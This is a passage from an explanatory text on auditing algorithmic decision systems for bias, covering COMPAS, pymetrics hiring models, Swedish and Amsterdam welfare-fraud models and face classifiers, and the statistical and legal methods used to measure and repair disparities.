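| Labelled medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

A positive prediction is unfavourable here. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium- or high-risk label. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

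ProPublica also ran a regression to compare defendants of the same age and sex with similar records, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure depends on how the regression adjusts for age and past offences. The reporters could not compare their adjustments with those in COMPAS because they did not have its formula.

The company, equivant, rejected the conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, objecting that the reporters' error rates "did not take into account the different base rates of recidivism". It preferred to judge the score by "accuracy equity", meaning that the score ranks defendants equally well within each race, and by "predictive parity", meaning equal precision. The last row of the table largely supports the company on precision. The gap is four percentage points, just short of statistical significance, and the risky label was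 slightly less reliable for white defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two standards conflict when base rates differ. For any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula can be derived by counting people. Suppose two groups each have 3,000 defendants, and a classifier has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both groups.

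| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend and labelled risky (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Labelled risky but do not reoffend | 650 | 520 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A precision of 0.6 means two false positives for every three true positives, which gives the third row. The group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer actual negatives, so its false positive rate is higher. With Broward County's base rates, the same precision and false negative rate would produce false positive rates of 46% and 28%, a gap almost as wide as the one ProPublica found.

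The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the classifier makes no false positives. Otherwise, an operator who equalises any two of the three quantities in the formula must let the third differ. To equalise false positive rates at 30% while keeping precision at 0.6 in both groups, the classifier would have to miss 55% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate and 32.5% in the other. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without assuming a threshold.

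This settled the factual part of the dispute. ProPublica and Northpointe had calculated different measures from compatible data, and no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both. It left open which measure should count. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, since that label may keep him in jail before trial. A judge reading the label wants to know how often it is right, and whether that depends on the defendant's race. Because of infra-marginality, neither measure establishes equal treatment.

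The theorem also takes the base rates as given. COMPAS predicts crime, but the audit counted people who returned to jail on new charges. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ by more than the true ones do, and Northpointe's defence depends partly on this difference in policing. An auditor cannot determine from the Broward County records whether this happened.

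Those records also contained an error that went unnoticed for three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, and so kept too many reoffenders in its data. This inflated the base rates and the precision but had little effect on the widely reported error rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only from those who did. Removing a third of the reoffenders at random would lower precision for all defendants from 61% to 51% but leave both error rates unchanged.

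### pymetrics, position by position

Employers that use pymetrics, now owned by Harver, ask applicants to play online games. One involves popping balloons and is meant to measure risk tolerance. For each position, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random players, then uses it to decide which applicants to recommend. Applicants who aren't recommended are unlikely to advance.

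Bommasani and colleagues examined 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not change or block the findings. The table gives the results for the four largest racial groups.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
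| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The pooled recommendation rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet 82 of the 772 testable positions, or 10.6%, had adverse impact against Black applicants. If the models for those 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have gone forward. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, much larger than a borderline failure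 of the rule would produce.

The 10.6% is a share of the positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position, but 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one is 31%.

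### Testing 772 positions

A position counted as having adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and its gap was significant on the pooled z-test. Among hundreds of positions, some will meet both conditions by chance, so the authors used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. The correction removed 54 positions from the count for Black applicants and nearly all from the count for Hispanic applicants. The authors add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much legally, because the EEOC could investigate a single employer.

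The test still has a weakness because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and a group can do best partly by chance. With four equally large groups and no real disparities, a given group would fall significantly behind the leader about 6% of the time, rather than the 2.5% that a z of 1.96 implies for a comparison chosen in advance. The four-fifths condition removes many of these false alarms, and a gap of 29 points is hard to attribute to them, but the true number of affected positions could be somewhat lower than 82.

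It could also be higher, because the test misses disparities in positions with few Black applicants. The 82 affected positions averaged about 490 applications from Black candidates, while the other tested positions averaged at most 170. Part of this difference probably arises because the test can detect a gap only where it has enough data, so some of the other 690 positions probably have adverse impact too.

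### Missing race data

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it, since they had no names to work from. They expect their results to understate the problem because some affected applicants did not state their race and some affected positions had fewer than the required 30 applicants who did.

This argument is sound for the totals, because more complete records could add to the 39,986 applications and the 82 positions. The argument is weaker for the percentages, because the untested positions could have adverse impact more or less often than the tested ones. Within a position, the ratio could also rise or fall if the people who answered differ from those who did not.

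The way pymetrics collects demographic data makes this less worrying than it sounds. Each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask about race. If an employer refuses, its positions drop out of the analysis without distorting the ratios for others. According to pymetrics, as reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), players see an optional survey after the games, and over 75% complete it. They don't yet know whether the model will recommend them, so rejection can't discourage them from answering.

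Location is a bigger problem for the legal interpretation, because only about a third of the applicants whose country is known were in the United States, and the most common city was London. Auditors can use the four-fifths rule to measure a disparity anywhere, but many of the affected positions may fall outside US employment law.

### Why earlier audits of pymetrics found no problem

Two earlier studies had been reassuring. In 2023, researchers from pymetrics published selection rates for many groups and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. They had pooled all positions, and Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled theirs. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the new study, said the earlier research also covered far fewer positions (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*).

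In a 2021 audit, Wilson and colleagues checked whether the vendor pymetrics followed its stated procedure for testing models before deployment. The company said it tested each model on a sample of more than 10,000 past players of its games, with equal numbers from each racial group, and rejected the model if any group's impact ratio was below 0.8. The auditors found that the company did this. They had access to source code and data, which outside auditors almost never get, and Bommasani and colleagues report that the auditors inspected seven models. pymetrics funded the audit and employed four of its eight authors, though the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

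A model can pass this test and still have adverse impact in use, because applicants for a particular job differ from the test sample. Suppose a model recommends 60% of white players and 50% of Black players in the sample, a ratio of 0.83. If the white applicants to one bank are better at the games and 66% of them pass, while the rate for Black applicants stays at 50%, the ratio falls to 0.76 without any change to the model. The vendor told Wilson and colleagues that it also monitored results among real applicants, but their audit did not cover that claim.

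According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the firm BABL AI now audits the assessment every year to comply with New York City's law, which allows an audit to pool positions. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 findings.

The new study does not explain the disparities. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, she says, someone near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also notes that the models learn from existing staff, who may not be very diverse, but says the paper has no causal evidence. The researchers also did not know how good the applicants were, how well the models predicted job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model would have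 worked as well, so they cannot say whether any employer broke the law.

### Rejection by every employer

Because many employers shared one vendor, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow individual applicants across employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten, whereas almost nobody would have been if the decisions were independent.

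Some of the overlap is mechanical, because the vendor stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and 42 models served positions at more than one company. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 models on 939 applicants to see whether anyone would be rejected by every model. Every applicant passed at least 52. But when the simulation limited people to positions that similar applicants had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

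The paper blames reliance on a single vendor, and supports this by comparison with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. However, the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with separate, accurate tests would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from employers' agreement about who is qualified.

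### The Swedish benefits model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to score these claims and sent those with the highest scores to investigators. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom working with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, first asked for information about the system in October 2021. The agency refused this request and nearly all later ones over three years, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it declared those confidential too.

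They got the data under Sweden's freedom-of-information law from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The inspectorate had used the data in a 2018 report, which concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each had found a mistake in the claim. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

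The random cases made the audit much stronger, because they included people the model would not have flagged. With them, the journalists could estimate the number of people with and without mistakes in each group among all 977,730 applicants, and so calculate error rates. In Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions*, the main results are as follows:

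| Group, compared with its opposite | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | Lower (men's is 1.08 times as high) |
| Foreign background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

These are ratios of very small rates, since the model selected only about 0.5% of applicants. Someone without a degree who had made no mistake still had well under a 1% chance of being wrongly investigated.

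For three of the groups, as with COMPAS, the model wrongly flagged more of their members, but its flags were also right more often. The agency could therefore have defended itself as Northpointe did. Lighthouse objects that these groups made up a larger share of the flagged cases than of the mistakes in the random sample. But this can happen even if the model's risk estimates are accurate, because a model that picks only the riskiest 0.5% of applicants can select a group far out of proportion to its share of all mistakes.

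The model's higher selection rate for women is harder to defend, because women did not make more mistakes than men in the random sample and the model was wrong about them more often. The sample had about 590 women and 460 men. If roughly a fifth of each made mistakes, the margin of error for the difference is about five percentage points. The sample could therefore have missed a small difference, but probably not one large enough to justify selecting women 1.5 times as often.

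The outcome needs careful interpretation because the dataset did not distinguish fraud from mistakes, which may be innocent. In its public estimates of fraud, the agency assumed intent whenever a claim had at least two wrongly paid days, so it counted nearly a quarter of faulty claims as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been about 6%.

### The agency's answer, and its own test

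The agency did not dispute the journalists' calculations. It replied that wrongly selecting someone does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But Lighthouse found that investigations delayed payments, and some parents had been left without money for essentials.

The agency had a procedure for checking equal treatment, which Lighthouse obtained and applied to the 2017 data. The procedure first compares each group's share of the cases the model flagged with its share of the random sample. The model fails this comparison if a group's share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have flagged about 3.5 women for every man before failing.

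Only groups that fail the first check are then checked for accuracy. This second check compares a group's share of the flagged cases with its share of the correct flags and allows a difference of ten percentage points. Suppose the model flags 50 people from each of two groups, and 10 of the flags in the first group and 15 in the second are correct. The first group has 50% of the flags and 40% of the correct ones, so it passes, although its precision is a third lower than the second group's. On the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first check, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second, so the model would have stayed in use.

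### What happened next

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cites the Lighthouse article among its reasons. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model was lawful, because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended.

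The agency told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It also no longer expected to need the model, because employers now report absences. The audit clearly prompted the inspection, and the agency stopped using the model during that inspection, but it has not accepted that the model discriminated.

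Risk scoring continues elsewhere in the agency. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a March report to the government, describes risk profiles as an integrated part of the agency's work, including one that compares sickness benefit with employers' pay records. The agency says it assesses the risk of discrimination before putting an AI system into use, but the report gives no results by group. Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026), published in June, says the agency was still developing the use of employers' absence data for parental benefits. Checking claims against employers' records could reduce the need to guess who is likely to make a mistake, though people whose employers report badly might then face more wrongful queries.

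### What each auditor could see

| | COMPAS | pymetrics, 2021 | pymetrics, 2026 | Swedish model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Sheriff and court records | Vendor | Vendor | Supervisory agency |
| Results for real cases | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| True outcomes | New charges, for high and low scores | No | No | Mistakes, for flagged cases and a random sample |
| Group labels | Race, sex and age | Self-reported, in a test sample | Race for 40% of applicants | Five traits, never combined |
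| Access to the model | None | Source code | Vendor ran it on request | None |

Only the auditors of COMPAS and the Swedish model could calculate error rates. The Swedish journalists received a separate file for each trait, so they could not check, for example, whether women with a foreign background fared worst. ProPublica had data on individuals and could have examined combinations of traits, but it did not know how judges had used the scores. If a high score led to detention or closer supervision, that may have changed whether the person reoffended.

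The pymetrics study is the largest of these audits but would be the hardest for others to check. ProPublica and Lighthouse published their data, which let Barenstein find the error in the COMPAS file. The pymetrics agreement barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it within a day of the agreement's end. Their access ended in December 2025. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

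## Using audit findings to repair a classifier

An audit that finds a disparity often gives clues about how to reduce it. Researchers call such repairs mitigations, and the right one depends on the disparity's source.

| Finding | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| High error rates for a group with few training examples | Collect more data from that group |
| Accurate predictions of an outcome that poorly measures what matters | Predict a different outcome |
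| The same score means different things in different groups | Recalibrate the scores or change the thresholds |
| Errors that follow a pattern, in a model the operator can't retrain | Correct the outputs |
| A disparity that varies between equally accurate models | Choose another model |

A list of flagged subgroups shows who is affected, but the operator usually needs more evidence to tell which row applies.

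### More representative data

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. Their test photos showed 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe, 46% of whom had darker skin. In some other face datasets of the time, the figure was about 5%. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women.

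The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, and within seven months all three had released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between the best and worst of four subgroups defined by sex and skin tone.

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
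|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, and no company achieved this by doing worse on lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM credited better training data, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to check how much of the improvement came from it.

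Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit did not cover. The two companies' error rates for darker-skinned women were 31% and 23%, respectively. This suggests that being named put pressure on companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

A company's own figures can make a repair look better than it is. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside auditors found 17%. IBM had counted only classifications its system made with at least 99% confidence. The improvement also may not carry over to other tasks. In 2019, a US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms found that some were 10 to 100 times as likely to wrongly match two Asian or African American faces as two white ones.

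### A different target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a disparity that more data would not have fixed. US health systems used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex health needs. The researchers examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Black patients at the score that qualified them automatically had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients at the same score.

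The model predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who treated cost as the true outcome would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The authors suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

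The researchers trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, to see how much the choice of target mattered. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
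| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for less of the total cost, but this is a drawback only if the programme is meant to find expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing records, and the improved model was still only planned when the paper appeared.

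Human review had done much less. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

### Correcting the outputs

An operator who buys a model from a vendor may be unable to change its training data or target. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) shows how to correct such a model's outputs instead. The Multiaccuracy Boost algorithm needs only the model's predictions and a fairly small set of cases with known outcomes.

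They call a classifier multiaccurate if, for every test c in a chosen class,

average of c(x) × [f(x) − y(x)] ≤ α

where f(x) is the predicted probability for case x, y(x) is the true outcome (1 or 0), and c(x) is a number between −1 and 1. A simple test sets c to −1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, which detects predictions that are too low. Suppose a subgroup makes up 10% of cases, and the classifier gives its members a 30% chance of an outcome that 50% of them have. The average is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the classifier fails if α is 0.01. A subgroup a tenth of that size with the same error would pass.

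The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the cases into those the original classifier predicts as positive and those it predicts as negative.
2. Train a simple model, called the auditor, to predict the error f(x) − y(x) from each case's features. Do this for all cases together and for each half.
3. Find which of the three auditors' predictions, h(x), best match the errors, as measured by the average of h(x) × [f(x) − y(x)]. If this average is at most α, stop.
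4. Otherwise, multiply f(x) by e^(−ηh(x)) for the cases that auditor covers, and rescale the result so that it is still a probability. The number η sets the size of the correction.
5. Return to step 2 with the corrected outputs and, ideally, new cases.

If the auditor expects a prediction to be too low, h is negative and the correction raises the prediction. For example, if f is 0.4, h is −0.5 and η is 1, the factor is 1.65. Multiplying the odds by this factor raises the prediction from 0.40 to 0.52, which is enough to reverse the decision.

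The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to 1/α². When the loop ends, the auditor can find no error pattern above the limit, but patterns too complicated for it to learn may remain. With few labelled cases, a more flexible auditor would start fitting noise.

Kim and colleagues also prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee. For any subgroup that the auditor checks and that makes up at least a share γ of the population,

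error rate after ≤ 3 × error rate before + 4β

as long as α is no more than βγ. For a subgroup with 10% of the population and an α of 0.001, β can be 0.01, so an error rate of 1% could rise to 7%. The authors consider the bound very pessimistic. Still, it allows a good deal of harm, and their own experiments show some.

They trained a network to classify faces as male or female on more than 200,000 photos. They then repaired it with two sets of labelled photos: 855 from *Gender Shades*, and LFW+a, in which 79% of the people are men. For comparison, they retrained the network's last two layers, which requires access to the model's internals. The table gives the error rates.

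| | *Gender Shades*: before | Boost | Retrained | LFW+a: before | Boost | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned or Black women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Other women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Darker-skinned or Black men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Other men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

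The repair reduced errors on women far more than it increased errors on men. On the 415 *Gender Shades* photos held back for testing, the error rates imply that errors on women fell from about 40 to 12, while errors on men rose from 1 to 4. An increase that small could be due to chance, but in the much larger LFW+a set, the error rate for all men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. The overall error rate of 4.1% for LFW+a looks too low, since the rates for men and women imply about 4.9%.

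The auditor received no race or skin tone labels, yet by the second round the photos with the largest predicted errors all showed dark-skinned women. It had more information about gender, which was the label it was learning from.

The quality of its labels limits how well Multiaccuracy Boost can repair a classifier. If a hospital had applied it to the health-care model using cost as the label, most of the racial disparity would have remained.

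### Changing thresholds and levelling down

Changing a threshold requires no training. The employer with 300 applicants selected 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Changing group B's threshold to select 20 more of its applicants would raise the impact ratio to 1.00. At least seven of those 20 would be people who failed the work trial, because only 13 of the group's rejected applicants passed it.

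Rejecting 40 more people from group A instead would be levelling down, or reducing a disparity by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. Requiring equalized odds can cause this unintentionally. Suppose a classifier can select 80% of capable applicants in group A while selecting 10% of incapable ones. In group B, where the classifier's scores are less informative, it can select only 60% of capable applicants at the same false positive rate. If the employer insists on a 10% false positive rate for both groups, it can equalise the true positive rates only by turning away a quarter of the capable people it would have selected from group A.

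US employers face a legal obstacle too. Since 1991, Title VII has barred them from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

Some repairs are meant to change results only for the worse-off group. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) estimate which distribution of inputs for that group would minimise the disparity, then adjust its members' inputs before they reach the classifier. Copying the other group's distribution instead can backfire if the inputs predict outcomes differently in the two groups. In one of their examples, copying widened the gap in false positive rates from 25 to 44 percentage points, while the distribution they estimated removed it. The adjustment is meant to improve the group's results on average, so some members could still get worse results. It also requires knowing people's group and treating them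 differently because of it, and Wang, Ustun and Calmon propose it only where that is legal, as it often is in medicine.

### How repairs did in a benchmark

Tomar tested several repairs on US census survey data. There were four prediction tasks, such as whether someone has a job, with 28 ways of splitting the data by year or state and five random seeds, for a total of 560 combinations. In each, the audit compared an ordinary model with four repairs:

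- Reweighing makes some training records count more than others.
- Feature mixing adds artificial records that blend people from different states and years.
- Protected-group mixing does the same using people's recorded groups.
- Threshold adjustment sets a separate threshold for each group to satisfy equalized odds.

Threshold adjustment narrowed the equalized-odds gap between cells (combinations of race and sex) by 8.7 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-off cell. Tomar concludes that the adjustment levels down, because accuracy fell for everyone and not just for one cell.

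The size of the loss is partly due to how Tomar measured it. The threshold method maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, whereas the other methods were optimised for ordinary accuracy. On the balanced measure, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 in the worst-off cell. Accuracy also counts a wrongly approved person the same as a wrongly rejected one. A benefits agency that approved more ineligible people would become less accurate without refusing anyone help, so the figures don't measure how many people were wrongly rejected.

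When threshold adjustment reduced a race or sex gap by at least one point, some measure of the gaps or accuracy across cells got worse 94.2% of the time. The same thing happened in 55.0% of comparisons between ordinary models that differed only in their seed. An auditor following Tomar's main rule would have rejected nearly all these repairs because they lost more than one point of overall accuracy. Among the 1.7% that met this limit, some measure got worse 61.7% of the time, which is too close to 55.0% to tell the two rates apart.

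The audit's recommendations were unstable too. Hiding some or all of the group labels from the repairs changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present, but with a new seed and new samples of records, changed it in 53.8%, so a company repeating the whole audit would get a different recommendation more often than not. Because the tests with hidden labels kept the same records, the comparison doesn't show that missing labels matter less than the seed alone.

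Many of these changes were between methods with nearly the same results. With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, but in that case reweighing and protected-group mixing produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model. Counting the three as one method reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar proposes that audit reports make nine disclosures to prevent such misreadings.

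| What the report should disclose | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Every method the audit could have recommended | Mistaking a change in the options for a real effect |
| 2. The selection rule, including accuracy limits and tie-breaks | Reading a recommendation without knowing what it optimises |
| 3. Which methods made identical predictions | Mistaking a new name for a new model |
| 4. How often the result changes in a rerun with all labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
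| 5. How many people have group labels | Taking a claim about coverage on trust |
| 6. Whether some groups lack labels more often | Assuming that labels are missing evenly |
| 7. Gaps between combinations of attributes | Missing a harm behind an improvement by race or sex alone |
| 8. Accuracy in the worst-off cell and overall | Mistaking levelling down for harm to one group |
| 9. Which cell is worst off, and how often that changes | Treating an unstable result as settled |

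Most of these take little work, since the auditor already has the data and needs at most one rerun. Tomar knows of no existing standard that requires the third, fourth or ninth. A useful tenth item would be the number of people in each group who gained or lost the favourable decision. Without those counts, a reader may be unable to tell levelling down from a repair that helped someone.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

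A repair that works on past data can fail on new cases. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that an early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the city's corrections included reweighting the training data.

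A common form of reweighting gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

share of people in the group × share with the outcome ÷ share with both

Suppose the training data contain 100 migrants and 100 other people, and caseworkers investigated 60 of the migrants and 40 of the others. Each investigated migrant gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 0.83, and each migrant who wasn't investigated gets 1.25. After weighting, both groups have a 50% investigation rate, so a model trained on the data is less likely to associate migrants with investigations.

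When Lighthouse Reports requested the code in 2023, its journalists found the city confident that its revised system was fair. Amsterdam then tried the model on real applications. The blog post reports that this time the model unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. A project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms the bias against women and says it contributed to the city's decision to scrap the system.

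One possible reason is that reweighting balances only the training data, and only across the groups the developer chose. New applicants may differ from past ones, and correcting for nationality can change how the model treats men and women. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. That is a good reason to run a limited pilot and report results for each group, as Amsterdam did, before relying on a repaired model.

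### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a model with a disparate impact will therefore almost always have an equally accurate alternative with a smaller disparity. Under US law, a plaintiff can win by presenting such an alternative.

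This invented alternative for the employer with 300 applicants makes the same number of correct decisions as the current classifier.

| | Current classifier | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 244 | 244 |
| Capable applicants selected | 117 | 116 |
| Incapable applicants selected | 13 | 12 |
| Group A selected | 100 of 200 | 88 of 200 |
| Group B selected | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
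| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The employer would have little reason to prefer the current classifier, although 12 fewer people from group A would be selected under the alternative.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when differing base rates make a disparity unavoidable. They measure a classifier's usefulness as

true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

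where λ is the relative cost of false positives. If the employer knew everyone's true outcome, it would select the capable 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The cheapest way to equalise those rates, with λ at 1, is to add 20 incapable people from group B. The true positive rate would still be 100%, and the false positive rate would be 20/140, so the usefulness would be 0.86. The employer's actual classifier scores only 0.64. An alternative with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness must therefore exist.

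So the employer can't defend the disparity just by pointing to the base rates. But this calculation depends on knowing who will succeed, which no employer knows in advance, and a résumé may not contain enough information to build the alternative.

Finding the best alternative can also be computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less disparate alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But a firm that knew everyone's true probabilities could efficiently get as close as it liked to the smallest possible disparity. Computational difficulty is therefore a weak excuse if the law counts only alternatives that are meaningfully better.

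The researchers also tried a simple search on census data. They trained up to 100 variants of a model by resampling its training data or changing its random seed, chose the one with the smallest selection gap on one set of people, and tested it on another. The changes are relative to the average variant.

| Model and search | Change in selection gap | Change in usefulness | Chosen variant had the smallest gap in the test |
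|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% of trials |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forests became both slightly fairer and more useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, the search produced no reliable reduction in disparity, and it picked the best variant in at most 1.8% of trials, not much better than the 1% expected by chance. A search that went beyond near-copies of the original model might find larger reductions.

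Even an honest search will sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against the penalties some scholars have suggested for firms that considered and rejected such models.

Courts face the opposite risk, that a plaintiff's alternative only looks better. A model that memorises the outcomes of everyone in the firm's old data and selects everyone in the new data would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues would count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if one could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the firm's on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to judge this without fresh test data, for example by asking whether the plaintiff's model is much more complex than the firm's. Plaintiffs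 may also have little data or computing power and know little about the model they are challenging, problems that *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) examines.

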